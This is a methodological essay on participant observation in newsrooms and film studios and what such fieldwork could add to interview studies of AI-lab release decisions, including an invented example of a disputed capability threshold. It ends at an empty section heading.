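# Participant observation inside frontier AI labs, and what newsroom ethnography could add to interview studies of safety decisions

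## What newsroom fieldwork is and which AI safety decisions it might explain

Participant observation is a social research method in which an observer spends long periods with a group of people, takes some part in their work and records what happens. Anthropologists developed it in the early twentieth century to study small societies far from home, and sociologists later used it in hospitals, courts and offices. Ethnography is research based mainly on participant observation, usually supplemented by interviews and documents. The word also refers to the resulting written account. Ethnography of people who make media, such as the staff of a newsroom or film studio, is called production ethnography.

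The method is relevant to artificial intelligence because a few companies now decide, largely out of public view, whether their models are safe enough to release. Outsiders learn about those decisions mostly from interviews, company documents and leaks. News organisations were once similarly closed. Anyone could read the news, but hardly any outsiders had seen editors decide what to publish, so some sociologists asked to observe newsrooms and stayed for months or years.

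*Ethnography of Newsroom Convergence* (Singer, 2008) describes an approach that combines observation, in-depth interviews, documents and surveys, with the researcher going to where the work happens. Most of the newsroom studies in Singer's review cover between one and four organisations. They aim to understand a particular place well and don't claim to represent the whole trade. Researchers try to stay open to things they had not planned to look for. They record events in fieldnotes, either at the time or soon after, and rely on informants, people in the setting who tell or show them how things work.

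### An afternoon at The New York Times

A scene in *Making News at The New York Times* (Usher, 2014) illustrates what newsroom fieldwork can yield. Nikki Usher, a media scholar, spent five months of 2010 inside the newspaper, mostly at a small round table near the financial reporters. On 10 February the paper's technology team in San Francisco told the business desk that Google had announced a plan to bring some communities faster broadband than any on the market. The desk's editors discussed the news at their 2.30 meeting, where they decide which stories to offer for the front page.

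The weather on the East Coast was bad that day, and the front page was short of breaking news. Adam Bryant, an editor, asked whether they could make the story a bigger deal "without lying to [the] reader". David Gallagher, the technology editor, found the announcement interesting but doubted that Google would become an internet provider. Another editor, Marcus Mabry, said, "They are news-free at Page One." Bryant told the technology editors to "pump it as much as you can before it bursts" and joked that they should use the word "hegemony".

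Nobody could recover that conversation from a finished article, and it does not appear in the newspaper's own account of how it fills the front page, which Usher quotes at length. In that account, editors meet at four o'clock with "the power to decide what was important in the world", and a senior editor explains that they choose what they feel are the day's most significant stories. He was probably sincere and correct, but his explanation was incomplete. The scene on the business desk shows that a story's significance depended partly on what else had happened that day, and that lower-ranking editors had begun to reshape the story before anyone at the four o'clock meeting judged it.

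Usher generally sat in on three newsroom meetings a day, and on about a month's worth of front-page meetings over the whole stay, and presents the Google discussion as an example of something editors did routinely. Someone who visited only that day would have had no way of knowing whether the discussion was typical.

### Hughes's complaint

Much research called ethnography involves no stay of this kind. In *Media anthropology and the problem of audience reception*, a chapter in *Made to Be Seen*, edited by Banks and Ruby (2011), the anthropologist Stephen Putnam Hughes (2011) writes that scholars in media and cultural studies took up ethnography with enthusiasm from the 1980s, but "more as a rhetorical trope than as a rigorous method of field research". They treated it as "a day job" and relied on discussion groups, questionnaires and interviews. With a few exceptions, he says, they did not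 immerse themselves for long in the everyday lives of the people they wrote about.

Hughes criticizes studies of audiences, such as television viewers and novel readers, and does not object to the newsroom studies. Later summaries of the chapter suggest a broader target. He also gives some credit to less intensive methods. One of his main examples is Janice Radway's 1984 book on romance readers, which studied a group of 42 women through a newsletter, questionnaires, discussions, interviews and some observation. These methods were enough for her to find a difference between what readers did with the books and what they said about them.

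Murphy and Kraidy, on whom Hughes draws, write in *International Communication, Ethnography, and the Challenge of Globalization* (2003) that audience researchers stopped short of fieldwork partly because few universities can spare the time and money that long fieldwork needs. The setting was another obstacle, since people use media in bedrooms, in cars and under headphones, where a researcher can hardly join in. Murphy and Kraidy also ask whether long immersion is the only way to do such research, or even the best one. *Ethnography of Media Production*, an article of January 2026, describes the meaning of "media ethnography" as still contested because communication scholars apply the term to a wide variety of practices. It defends long engagement as the way to see media production from behind the scenes.

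Research on AI companies could easily be just as loose. Someone who interviewed twenty employees and visited the office twice could publish the result as an ethnography of AI safety, and few readers would object. If Hughes's demand is fair, such a study needs to meet what may be called fieldwork standards, the conditions that make an observer's account trustworthy: length of stay, range of access, the observer's own notes, protection for informants and freedom to publish.

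Usher's study shows roughly what newsroom fieldwork requires and where even a good study has to compromise. Usher spent more than 700 hours in the newsroom, followed 36 people through their working days, reading their email and chat messages alongside them, interviewed 81, and typed about ten single-spaced pages of notes a day. Usher left out the names of journalists who criticised the newspaper unless they asked otherwise. Usher was less free to decide what to publish, having agreed with the newspaper's lawyers to avoid the business model and delicate subjects such as sourcing. The newspaper could also check the original dissertation for factual errors and breaches of that agreement. Usher did not change the dissertation's argument.

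### The decisions in question

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their staff, and sometimes outsiders, run safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, or behaves harmfully, such as by deceiving its users. A safety framework is a company's published rules for which test results require which safeguards and who decides. A system card is the report the company publishes with a model to describe the tests and their results. The release decision is the choice to deploy, delay, restrict or withhold a model, and it can cover use inside the company as well as release to the public.

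All of this leaves much to judgement. Staff must choose which tests to run and how hard to push the model in them. They must also decide whether a surprising score is a finding or a fault in the test, whether a year-old rule covers the current case, and how much of the argument belongs in the system card. Fieldwork might help explain these decisions, which groups of people make at work and under time pressure. It would be less useful for determining whether a test measures the danger, which is a technical question.

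*Making News by Doing Work* (1973), a study of how journalists sort events into types of news, suggests what to look for. The sociologist Gaye Tuchman spent just over two years observing a newspaper and a television station in one American city. When she asked journalists to define the types, they answered by subject matter, saying that hard news was important and soft news was interesting. These definitions did not predict how they used the words. The television station ran as soft features some events that its main competitor treated as hard news. Journalists applied the labels according to practical matters, such as whether an event had a set date and how quickly a report of it would go stale.

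Staff at a frontier lab presumably also have labels for results that must stop a release and for results that can wait. It is unclear whether they choose a label based on the size of the danger or on the schedule, and asking them to define the labels may not settle it.

### Three kinds of evidence

A researcher can learn how a group reached a decision from self-report, the written record and observation. Self-report is what people say about their own conduct in an interview, a questionnaire or a memoir. The written record consists of the test reports, messages, minutes and drafts that staff produced as they worked, and whatever the organisation eventually published. Observation requires that someone was there taking notes.

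Careful fieldworkers distinguish what they saw from what they were told, even within a single story. Tuchman describes the newspaper on the night of 31 March 1968, when President Johnson unexpectedly announced that he would not run for re-election and an assistant city editor ran shouting into the newsroom. She explains in a footnote that she did not see the editor do this; five newsmen told her about it that evening. She makes the same distinction for the night of Martin Luther King's death, when she was at the newspaper and had to reconstruct events at the television station from what its staff told her later.

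An invented case shows what each kind of evidence would capture in a lab. Suppose a company plans to release a model on a Thursday. Its safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks. On Monday the model completes 46 per cent. On Tuesday two engineers give it better tools and more attempts, and it completes 54 per cent. The head of testing wants a two-week delay to repeat the test. The product manager objects that no ordinary user would have Tuesday's set-up. At a meeting on Wednesday the head of safety rules that Monday's run counts, so the company will release the model on time without the extra safeguards and the team will repeat the test afterwards.

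An interviewer arrives six months later. The head of safety says that the company followed its framework. The product manager remembers a good discussion and no serious dispute. The head of testing says that her colleagues heard her out, then adds that she had lost a similar argument in the spring and had decided beforehand how hard to push this time. That last remark is valuable, and probably only an interview would reveal it, since she neither wrote it down nor mentioned it at the meeting. All three may be honest, but the interviewer can't tell whose memory of Wednesday is most accurate.

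A researcher with the company's files has both scores with their dates, the message in which the product manager first objected, and a memo in which the head of safety justifies the ruling by saying that the model stayed below the threshold "under standard conditions". These files are the best evidence available of whether the company kept its own rule. Outsiders normally get only the system card, which staff wrote for publication. It gives the 46 per cent score and mentions in half a sentence that other set-ups produced higher ones. Even the full files would not show where the phrase "standard conditions" came from if somebody first used it in conversation.

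An observer at the meeting hears someone coin the phrase. Her notes record that the release date was on the first slide, and that people spent most of the half-hour discussing which run was standard and very little on how someone could misuse a model that scored 54 per cent. The head of testing began to ask for her two weeks but dropped the request when the head of safety asked who would staff the work. Neither of Tuesday's engineers was in the room. But the observer doesn't know about a phone call between the head of safety and the chief executive the night before, and she cannot tell what her note-taking kept people from saying. Researchers call this second problem reactivity, meaning that people change their behaviour when they are watched.

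Her notes still do not establish that the deadline decided the matter. A date on a slide and a question about staffing are equally consistent with a sincere view that Tuesday's set-up was unrealistic. To distinguish the two explanations, she would need to know how the same people treated a borderline score when no launch was near, and whether they objected as readily to an unrealistic set-up when it made the model look safer. An observer who stayed for a year might see enough such meetings to tell. An interviewer would have to ask people to recall a dozen minor meetings they had no reason to remember, and the files would help only where somebody had written the argument down.

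A year's stay is a lot to ask of a frontier lab, which has unreleased models, security flaws and commercial plans to protect, and which can refuse. Social scientists call research on people with that power "studying up." In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit some outside evaluators, but their task is to test models and safeguards, not to study how staff make decisions. Which standards of newsroom fieldwork can a researcher meet in a frontier lab, and which fail because the company limits access?

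## How researchers did fieldwork in newsrooms and film studios

The sociologist Herbert Gans had hardly any earlier studies to copy when he began observing American television news in October 1965. Reese's chapter on Gans, *Managing the symbolic arena*, draws on letters between the two men and quotes Gans as saying that he, Tuchman and a few others finished at about the same time and could not influence one another. They still worked in much the same way, obtaining permission, picking a place to watch from, staying, writing notes, asking questions, checking their material, leaving and publishing.

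Seven studies illustrate these steps. The anthropologist Hortense Powdermaker, who had earlier worked in Melanesia, studied the film industry for *Hollywood, the Dream Factory* (1950). Tuchman's *Making News* (1978) covers local journalism, and Gans's *Deciding What's News* (1979) covers two national television networks and two news magazines. Schlesinger examined the BBC's news division in his doctoral thesis, *The social organisation of news production* (1975), which preceded his book *Putting "Reality" Together* (1978). The anthropologist Georgina Born studied the BBC as a whole in *Uncertain Vision* (2004). In the digital period, Usher studied The New York Times, and Mabweazara's *'Ethnography as Negotiated Lived Experience'* (2013) examined how Zimbabwean newspaper journalists used the internet.

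| Study | Site | Period | Time on site | Observer's role | Conditions of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powdermaker | Hollywood film industry | Late 1940s | A year | Visiting anthropologist and interviewer | Willing interviewees; anonymous case histories |
| Tuchman | A newspaper and a television station in one American city | Around 1968 | Just over two years | Observer who also asked staff about events she had missed | Both outlets stayed anonymous |
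| Gans | NBC, CBS, Newsweek, Time | 1965 to 1969, and 1975 | About six months at each network and three at each magazine, then return visits | Observer who kept the journalists' hours | Each organisation admitted him separately; three let him back in 1975 |
| Schlesinger | BBC News Division, London | 1972–3 | At most two years | Doctoral researcher | Access that he later described as hard to get and insecure |
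| Born | BBC | Mainly the later 1990s | Three years of research funding | Anthropologist | Access to all ranks |
| Mabweazara | Six Zimbabwean newspapers | June to December 2008 | Up to seven months across all six | Observer, in the newsroom and online | Earlier connections with the newsrooms |
| Usher | The New York Times, mainly its business desk | Early 2010 | Five months, over 700 hours | Observer with a seat near the financial reporters | Agreement with the newspaper's lawyers on subjects to avoid |

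Born's three years are the length of her funding, and she may have spent less time than that inside the BBC.

### Getting in

Even with managers' permission to be in the building, an observer depends on staff being willing to talk. *A Review of the Participant Observation Method in Journalism* (Shin and Miller, 2022) lists what a researcher has to settle with managers: the number of visits, the hours, the activities open to the observer, access to documents and how identities will be protected. Staff lower down worry that their bosses will punish them for something the observer writes. Shin and Miller quote a study by Erjavec and Poler Kovačič in which journalists agreed to take part only after a firm assurance that nobody would learn who they were.

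Approval from senior management can make staff suspicious of a researcher. The media scholar Marenet Jordaan, whom Shin and Miller also quote, approached the chief executive of the South African company Media24 about six months before her first visit. His consent helped her keep going, but she had to assure journalists again and again that she did not work for the company and had not come to spy on them for their managers.

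Organisations that admit an independent observer risk criticism because, as Paterson (2016) explains in *The Ethnography of Digital Journalism*, a practice that makes sense within a business may look irresponsible or arrogant to outsiders. Familiarity with the trade seems to make access easier. Production researchers who answered a small survey by Paterson and Anna Zoellner generally thought that professional experience in the media gave them an important advantage, and Mabweazara found his access relaxed because he already knew most of the journalists. Paterson, Lee and colleagues (2016) report in *Advancing Media Production Research* that British media organisations became harder to enter after the scandals over phone hacking by newspapers and over the broadcaster Jimmy Savile.

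Nobody knows how often organisations refuse researchers access because, as Paterson notes, researchers tend not to publish accounts of their failures. Hollywood studios turned away the anthropologist Sherry Ortner decades after Powdermaker's year there. The seven studies in the table therefore include only researchers who got access, probably on better terms than most applicants could expect.

Born's access was among the widest. She could talk to people at every level of the BBC, whereas an observer who sees only one level has little to check that level's view of the others against. ScienceBlog's *Uncertain Vision* (2004), an announcement of her book, calls her research the first of its kind inside the BBC. That overlooks Schlesinger's fieldwork there in the early 1970s, although he studied the news division.

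### Choosing where to stand

An observer's location determines what they can record. Because the BBC made radio news in Broadcasting House and television news in Television Centre, Schlesinger worked in both buildings. Usher sat near the financial reporters and could observe their desk more closely than the others. Some researchers follow individuals instead of sitting in one room. Matthias Revers shadowed four reporters from three news organisations around a state capitol, and Robert Steele rode in the back seat while television crews drove to and from their stories.

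In *Ethnography*, a guide to what journal reviewers look for, Singer (2009) calls it a red flag when a researcher appears to have chosen a newsroom mainly because it was close to campus. She would rather see an unusual newsroom that can teach a great deal than a typical one that can teach little. In practice, researchers can choose only among organisations that agree to be studied.

Screens have made the choice more difficult. When the Norwegian researcher Steen Steensen observed an online newsroom, he was puzzled by the silence. It took him several days to realise that the journalists were talking by chat, although they sat within earshot of one another, and a couple more to learn to tell from their posture when the chat concerned something important. An observer who stayed for only two days would have missed these conversations. Jordaan found that permission to join internal discussions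 on Slack or WhatsApp was hard to obtain, partly for ethical reasons, and sometimes sat behind a journalist and watched the screen instead. Bunce, Wright and Scott were able to follow journalists' conversations on Slack. In a software company, much of the argument about a decision may take place in writing, and an observer in the office without access to the chat could miss most of it.

Mabweazara warns against the opposite mistake of observing only online. A researcher who does this depends on what the people being studied choose to share, and easily misreads messages without knowing the relationships behind them. Mabweazara moved between the newsroom and the internet, and used what he found in one to decide what to look for in the other.

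### How long to stay

Methodologists disagree about how long fieldwork must last. Of those Shin and Miller cite, one accepts two to three months for a journal article but recommends a few years for a book or a sensitive subject. Another wants at least a year for any rigorous ethnography. David Ryfe, who did a long study of American newsrooms, doubts that fieldwork can capture how a newsroom changes unless it lasts many months, though he concedes that few academics now have the time.

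Actual stays are often far shorter. Shin and Miller calculated an average of 27.8 days, counting eight hours as a day, across the 71 articles that gave a length in hours, days or weeks. This understates the average for the field because it leaves out articles that gave their stay in months or years, about one in six of the total. Even so, the stays behind the well-known books were much longer. Usher's 700 hours come to about 88 days by the same conversion, and Gans's main stints at his four organisations add up to roughly a year and a half.

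A long stay shows which events are typical, gives people time to get used to the observer, and makes the observer more likely to be there when something goes wrong. In an essay that Paterson discusses, Schlesinger argued that fieldwork is uniquely suited to catching crises, when an organisation quarrels over how to frame the news and has to revise its routines. Researchers cannot schedule a visit to coincide with such a crisis. Gans stayed up with the news magazines' staff until three or four in the morning on the night before the magazines went to press, and was sometimes half asleep the next day.

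The more newsrooms a researcher studies, the less time they can spend in each. Mabweazara studied six newspapers in seven months, which left little more than a month for each unless he visited several at once. Pablo Boczkowski, whose study of online news Singer summarises, spent four to five months on each of three newsrooms and accumulated 700 hours of observation and 142 interviews. Usher spent as many hours at a single newspaper. Studies on this scale take a lot of time, and Paterson, Lee and colleagues observe that doctoral researchers now do most of them. Tuchman, Schlesinger and Usher all began their newsroom research as doctoral students.

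### Taking part

Participant observation ranges from sitting silently in a corner to doing the job. A scheme the sociologist Raymond Gold published in 1958, still in common use, places researchers on a scale from complete observer to complete participant, with two mixed roles in between. Their position depends on how much they interact with the people they study and whether those people know they are researchers.

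Several newsroom researchers have worked for the organisation they studied. Hettinga was an unpaid intern two days a week at a small American newspaper, whose managing editor had no objection to the research if it did not interfere with the internship duties. In Eckman and Lindlof's study, one co-author worked full-time in the department that produced a newspaper's advertorials, which are advertisements written to resemble articles. Jenni Hokka joined a group developing a new journalistic project, told the others she had no training as a journalist, and concluded that they trusted her more as a colleague than they would have trusted a silent onlooker. Joyce Nip, by contrast, kept quiet except on social occasions and expressed no opinion on journalistic matters, so as to affect events as little as possible.

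Each choice has drawbacks. People may hide things from a silent stranger with a notebook. A researcher who works as a colleague hears more but has work to do, has less freedom to move around, and may come to see the organisation's problems as its staff see them. The job also makes the researcher partly responsible for the events under study. Anthropologists call excessive identification with the people studied "going native", and Mabweazara tried to prevent it by watching his own behaviour. He began as an ignorant stranger who needed everything explained. Later, whenever he felt he was getting too friendly with journalists he had known before, he stepped back for a while.

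Observers also bring opinions with them. Gans told Reese that he made no secret of his generally left-liberal views but believed that ideology should stay out of the empirical work. Social scientists have long disagreed about whether anyone can separate the two cleanly. Singer takes the position more common today, that an observer's viewpoint inevitably colours the account, and that researchers should therefore describe theirs to readers, especially if they once worked in the trade they are studying.

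### Notes and conversations

Observers' fieldnotes are their evidence, and the usual advice is to finish them within 48 hours of the event. The notes should record who was present, what people did and said, and how the room looked, and should make clear which parts are the observer's interpretation. Gans called fieldwork, including the writing up, "a sixteen-hour methodology". For one of Boczkowski's later projects, research assistants completed 85 observation sessions of four hours each and produced 200,000 words of notes, or about 2,350 words a session.

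Such detail lets a researcher return, months later, to a remark that seemed trivial at the time. Other scholars can also use the notes to test the researcher's interpretation. Both uses require the researcher to control the notes, because an organisation that could edit them, or keep them when the researcher left, would decide what evidence survived.

Fieldworkers ask questions throughout the day, and Shin and Miller treat this casual conversation as part of participant observation because it helps the observer understand something that has just happened. They count a formal interview, with an appointment and a list of questions, as a separate method. The two work best in sequence. Jordaan, for example, often took her interview questions from her fieldnotes, so she could ask journalists about a particular event instead of how they generally worked.

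Powdermaker found people in Hollywood easy to interview. Time's *Curious Native Customs*, a review of her book, quotes her explanation that "the level of frustration was high, and frustrated people love to talk". But if the discontented talk most, a study that relies on willing talkers will exaggerate discontent. An observer can partly correct for this by also spending time with people who have no complaints and nothing they particularly want to say.

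### Checking one source against another

Each observation depends on what one person notices, and fieldworkers try to compensate by comparing sources, a practice they call triangulation. In an early example, the political scientist Edward Epstein compared what television journalists told him in interviews with what their programmes broadcast, and found discrepancies. Alongside his observation, Gans counted the people and activities that appeared in Newsweek in alternate months of 1967, 1971 and 1975. Vandendaele and Jacobs recorded the meetings at which newspaper staff planned articles, and took their own screenshots of those articles at various stages to follow a text from discussion to print.

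That last method would suit research on AI companies particularly well, because system cards also go through drafts. A researcher who had listened to a meeting and could compare the drafts from before and after it would have two records of the same decision, and the drafts would not depend on anyone's memory.

Researchers can also show their interpretation to the people it concerns, which methodologists call member checking. Boczkowski sent preliminary findings to key staff at each newsroom and later sent them chapters or the whole text. Maria Konow Lund sent her informants their quotations with the full article, received very few comments, and took this as a sign of accuracy. This is weak evidence, because busy people may not read an academic article closely and those who dislike it may prefer not to start an argument. Some scholars reject the premise of member checking, since members of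 an organisation may disagree about what happened there. The practice is most useful for catching factual errors, but it becomes risky if the organisation treats an invitation to comment as a right to approve.

### Leaving and publishing

In principle, a researcher leaves when new observations stop adding anything, a point known as theoretical saturation. In a study by Patrick Ferrucci and colleagues, which Shin and Miller quote, fieldwork began in mid-January 2013 and the information was becoming repetitive by the beginning of April. The researcher stayed another week to make sure, and left after 367.5 hours over 43 days. Often, though, researchers leave because their permission runs out, and they may miss the most informative events. Gans partly remedied this by returning in 1975, when he compared three of his four organisations with what he had seen there in the 1960s.

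These studies took years to publish. Gans finished his main fieldwork in 1969 and published in 1979. Schlesinger's book appeared five years after his fieldwork, and Usher's appeared after four. A frontier lab may release many models in that time, so this kind of fieldwork is better suited to explaining habits that persist across releases than to exposing a particular bad decision in time to change it.

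The delay gives informants a little protection, but most of it has to come from the researcher. Singer writes that a journalist's first responsibility is to serve the public, while an ethnographer's is to do no harm to the people studied. The ethnographer must therefore explain the research to them, obtain their consent and, as standard practice, use pseudonyms. Pseudonyms work well for a newspaper in an unnamed city but less well at the BBC or The New York Times, where colleagues could identify a department head from the job alone.

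Organisations also have an interest in what researchers publish. In the mid-1970s, a group of researchers at Glasgow compared television news with the events it covered and published the results as *Bad News*. According to Variant (1999), the BBC was hostile before the project began and hinted at trouble over copyright. The group was analysing broadcasts, so it didn't need permission to enter a newsroom. A resident observer is in a weaker position, because they have usually signed an agreement to get in. Usher's agreement with the newspaper's lawyers fixed in advance what the company could object to, which limited both Usher and the company.

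### How much of this researchers report

A reader can judge a field study only if its author describes how the fieldwork went. To find out how often authors do so, Shin and Miller searched a database of communication journals for 1960 to 2020 and kept 150 articles, from 55 journals, that reported participant observation connected with news. Two coders checked each article for eight items that anthropology and sociology textbooks recommend reporting.

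| Reporting standard | Share of the 150 articles that met it |
|---|---|
| Reasons for choosing the site | 67.3% |
| How the researcher negotiated access | 25.3% |
| The observer's degree of participation | 58.0% |
| How the researcher built trust | 9.3% |
| Informal interviews or documents used in the field | 50.0% |
| Use of fieldnotes | 37.3% |
| Reasons for leaving | 5.3% |
| Some check on the trustworthiness of the data | 93.3% |

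The figures measure what researchers reported, not everything they did. Nearly two-thirds didn't mention keeping notes, but many of them probably did, and all of them must have gained access, whether or not they described how. The coders also read only the abstracts, introductions, method sections and footnotes, so they would have missed details given elsewhere. Journal articles are short, and Shin and Miller ask editors to allow more space for methods. The sample consists entirely of articles, 102 of them from 2011 to 2020, so it leaves out the classic books.

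The one high score comes almost entirely from formal interviews, which 90.7 per cent of the articles reported. Only 8.7 per cent mentioned checking interpretations with the people studied, and a single article mentioned asking outside colleagues to examine them. Most authors therefore checked what they had seen by asking people about it. Interviews can explain a puzzling action or correct a misunderstanding, but they are a poor check when people have a reason to describe their conduct as better or tidier than it was, which is where observation was supposed to help.

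Three-quarters of the articles did not explain what access the researcher had negotiated, a gap that is more serious for research on powerful organisations. A reader of a study from inside an AI company would need to know which meetings were closed to the researcher, who chose the interviewees and whether the company read the text before publication, because those terms could explain a favourable conclusion as easily as good conduct could.

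### Reliance on the 1970s

Paterson complains that scholars still rely too heavily on a single remarkable period of research. The studies by Tuchman, Gans, Epstein and Schlesinger explained how large news organisations worked when a few of them dominated the supply of news. Interest in long newsroom fieldwork faded from the 1980s until roughly the decade before Paterson wrote. Online news grew during that time, and for years scholars made many predictions about it but rarely observed how people produced it.

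Later researchers changed where they looked. C. W. Anderson followed news across the many people and institutions that now contribute to it, and Paterson went to three international television news agencies, which supply pictures to broadcasters around the world. Jannie Møller Hartley tested Tuchman's categories of news in Danish online newsrooms and found them still useful, although they needed additions to account for the speed of online publishing. Her result counts against discarding the 1970s studies. Paterson does not propose discarding them either, and he accepts that newsrooms often remain the main places where journalists decide things together, but he objects to using old observations as a substitute for new ones.

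A related weakness is that findings from one site may not apply to others. Gans wrote that his book was really about national journalism in general, rather than four news organisations. Reese answers that the television networks and news magazines Gans studied had a particular mission to address the whole nation, so some of what Gans attributed to "the news" may have come from his choice of sites. To address this problem, Boczkowski chose three newsrooms that differed in their use of multimedia and interactivity, so that he could check whether differences in results went with differences in organisation. A study of a single frontier lab would face Reese's objection, since the companies differ in their rules, their commercial position and what they tell staff about danger.

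### Seven standards for a stay inside an organisation

Shin and Miller's eight items cover what an author should tell readers, but a researcher could report all eight faithfully after seeing only what managers had arranged. The newsroom and studio fieldwork suggests further conditions on what the observer can see, keep and publish. Even good studies don't meet all of them. Usher watched only one newspaper, and Mabweazara compared newsrooms but had less time in each.

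1. Length of stay: the observer remains for months, long enough for people to get used to being watched and for the same kind of decision to come up several times.
2. Presence at unplanned events: the observer can be there without an appointment, including late at night, when a routine fails or somebody calls a meeting at short notice.
3. Free choice of whom to watch: the observer decides which people, meetings and written channels to follow, and can go to junior staff without a manager's introduction.
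4. Notes the observer keeps: the observer writes a personal record at the time or soon afterwards and takes it away on leaving, and the organisation can neither edit nor withhold it.
5. Protection of informants: people know what the research is for, can decline to take part, and can speak without their managers learning who said what.
6. Freedom to publish: the organisation may correct errors of fact and protect secrets agreed in advance, but it cannot veto or rewrite the conclusions.
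7. Comparison between sites: the observer, or another researcher with the same questions, studies more than one organisation, so that readers can tell a local habit from a general one.

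## What watching people work adds to asking them about it

A researcher who met all seven standards might spend two years observing two companies, while an interviewer could question a hundred people at a dozen companies in the same time. Sociologists have argued since the 1950s about what observation adds to interviews, and the answer depends largely on what the researcher wants to explain.

### What medical students meant by a "crock"

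Howard Becker and Blanche Geer, sociologists who were then following students through medical school, made the case for observation in a 1957 article, *Participant Observation and Interviewing*. They define complete evidence as a record of an event, what came before and after it, and how participants and onlookers explained it at each stage. An observer can collect all of this, while an interviewer gets only the explanations, usually later and from one person at a time.

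Explanations might be enough if they were reliable, but the rest of the article gives reasons why they often aren't. One is that people can't always define the words they use. Early in the fieldwork, a student called a patient a "crock" and told the researchers that the word meant someone with psychosomatic complaints. They asked whether it applied to a man on the ward whose ulcer a doctor had called psychosomatic. The student said no but couldn't explain why. After several weeks of discussing cases on the ward, Becker and Geer worked out that a crock was a patient with many symptoms and no disease anyone could find. An interviewer would probably have accepted the student's first definition.

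People also leave things out, because they take them for granted or would rather not discuss them. Employees who believe their superiors want to harm them will sincerely report hostility where an onlooker sees none. People who have changed their minds often cannot recall how they used to think. This could affect interviews at any company whose rules have changed over the years, since an employee who now accepts a looser rule may not remember once thinking it was loose.

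Becker and Geer wanted researchers to keep interviewing, but to treat participant observation as a yardstick. They also wanted interviewers to explain how they inferred what probably happened from what someone said, and to check that inference by observation where they could.

Martin Trow, a sociologist who had worked on a large survey of a printers' union, objected to judging other methods against participant observation. He argued that the research question should decide the method. A researcher sitting in one workshop could not have observed the politics of the whole union. Trow also pointed out that people keep some opinions from their colleagues and may express them more readily to an interviewer in private.

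His principle is hard to dispute, but it leaves open which questions suit which method. Jorgensen's textbook *Participant Observation* (1989) recommends observation when little is known about a subject, when insiders and outsiders see it differently, or when it happens out of public view. It recommends surveys and experiments for questions about large populations, measurable amounts or the exact causal relations between a few variables. By those criteria, observation is the way to study how one company decided to release a model, provided that the company lets an observer in, and a survey is the way to find out how many safety staff across the industry feel free to object to a release.

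### When people's words don't match their actions

Becker and Geer relied mainly on their own fieldwork to show that people's accounts can mislead. In *Talk Is Cheap*, Jerolmack and Khan (2014) brought together evidence from many other settings. They use the term "attitudinal fallacy" for the error of inferring how people act in a situation from what they say about it.

The oldest of their examples dates from the 1930s, when Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. Hotels, restaurants and campgrounds served them on all but one of 251 visits. When he later asked the same businesses whether they would accept a Chinese guest, only one said yes. In a 2005 study, Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian compared employers' survey answers with how those employers responded when young men applied for jobs. The survey implied that 61.7 per cent would call back a black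 applicant with a criminal record, but only 14.7 per cent of such applicants got a call.

The hotel owners behaved better than they said they would, while the employers behaved worse, so a researcher can't correct self-reports just by assuming that people flatter themselves.

People can say one thing and do another without lying. Jerolmack and Khan discuss a 1958 example of a young housewife who tells an interviewer that she believes in careful budgeting, then buys a dress she cannot afford while shopping with a friend she competes with. Her opinion and her purchase belong to different situations, so neither is her "real" attitude. If that is right, a better interview question will not uncover a fixed attitude that predicts what she will buy.

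The argument also applies to group action, which matters more for decisions at work. People usually act together, and a group may do something that none of its members intended. Interviewing them one by one yields separate accounts and may miss how they influenced one another. Jerolmack and Khan conclude that anyone making claims about conduct should either observe it or show that accounts of that kind have predicted it before, as people's stated voting intentions usually predict how they vote.

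Annette Lareau's research on families shows that observation can reveal what people leave out even when they answer sincerely. In interviews, middle-class and working-class mothers expressed similar beliefs about devoted mothering. But when Lareau observed families at home, she saw middle-class parents fill their children's days with organised activities and negotiate with them, while working-class parents gave children more free time but set firmer rules. The parents took these habits so much for granted that they could not readily describe them.

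This evidence gives only limited support for long fieldwork. LaPiere staged his visits, and Pager and Quillian staged their job applications, so these studies show the value of checking behaviour but not that a researcher has to stay for a year. The largest discrepancies also come from comparing actions with general or hypothetical answers. An interviewer who asks what happened at last month's meeting is asking for a memory, and Jerolmack and Khan accept that interviews can help reconstruct past events. In two of their other examples, people did misreport what they had done. Factory workers exaggerated how often they attended union meetings, and Americans report going to church about twice as often as they do. But these are habits, which may be easier to misreport than a single memorable dispute.

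### What an observer cannot see

Lamont and Swidler, two sociologists known for their interview research, replied the same year in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing* (2014). They take a position close to Trow's, that "there are no good and bad techniques of data collection", only better and worse ways of using them. They think a narrow concern with whether attitudes predict behaviour leaves out much of what sociologists study, such as how people classify one another, what they hope for and what lets them think of themselves as good.

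They also doubt that observation explains behaviour as well as its advocates suggest. Seeing someone act doesn't necessarily tell an observer why they did it, and much of a person's situation is invisible. Two people in the same conversation may act differently because one has a family who could help in an emergency and the other has a prison record. At a meeting about an AI model, the hidden circumstance might be a visa that depends on the job or an offer from a competitor, and an observer would have to ask to find out.

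Interviewers can also plan their comparisons. For one study, Lamont matched French and American men by education and occupation to compare how they judged other people. An observer depends more on luck. Jay MacLeod's study of a housing project compared a rebellious group of young white men with an ambitious group of young black men, and Lamont and Swidler ask what he would have concluded if he had met a different pair of groups. They add that the past is hard to observe. A researcher who stays for a year hears little about earlier events without asking.

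But they acknowledge that interviews encourage people to tell coherent stories, and that a life told in hindsight seems to have had a direction it lacked at the time. This weakness bears directly on safety decisions, because after a company has released a model without any disaster, its staff may remember the decision as more obvious than it was. Swidler reduced this risk somewhat by asking for examples when interviewees generalised and sometimes challenging their reasoning.

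Tavory (2020), discussing the debate over the attitudinal fallacy in *Interviews and Inference*, notes one reply to it, which is that talk is a kind of action. This is especially true of a release decision, which consists largely of people talking and writing to each other. When a head of safety tells a meeting that a result is acceptable, the remark may settle the matter, whereas the same words spoken to an interviewer six months later only defend the decision.

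The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Jerolmack and Khan do not regard ethnography as the best method for every purpose, and Lamont and Swidler call it superior to interviews for studying how people interact in natural settings. They still disagree about how much of sociology should be about action. For studying how a group made a decision at work, both arguments support observation with interviews alongside it.

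### Whether interviews could have found what newsroom observers found

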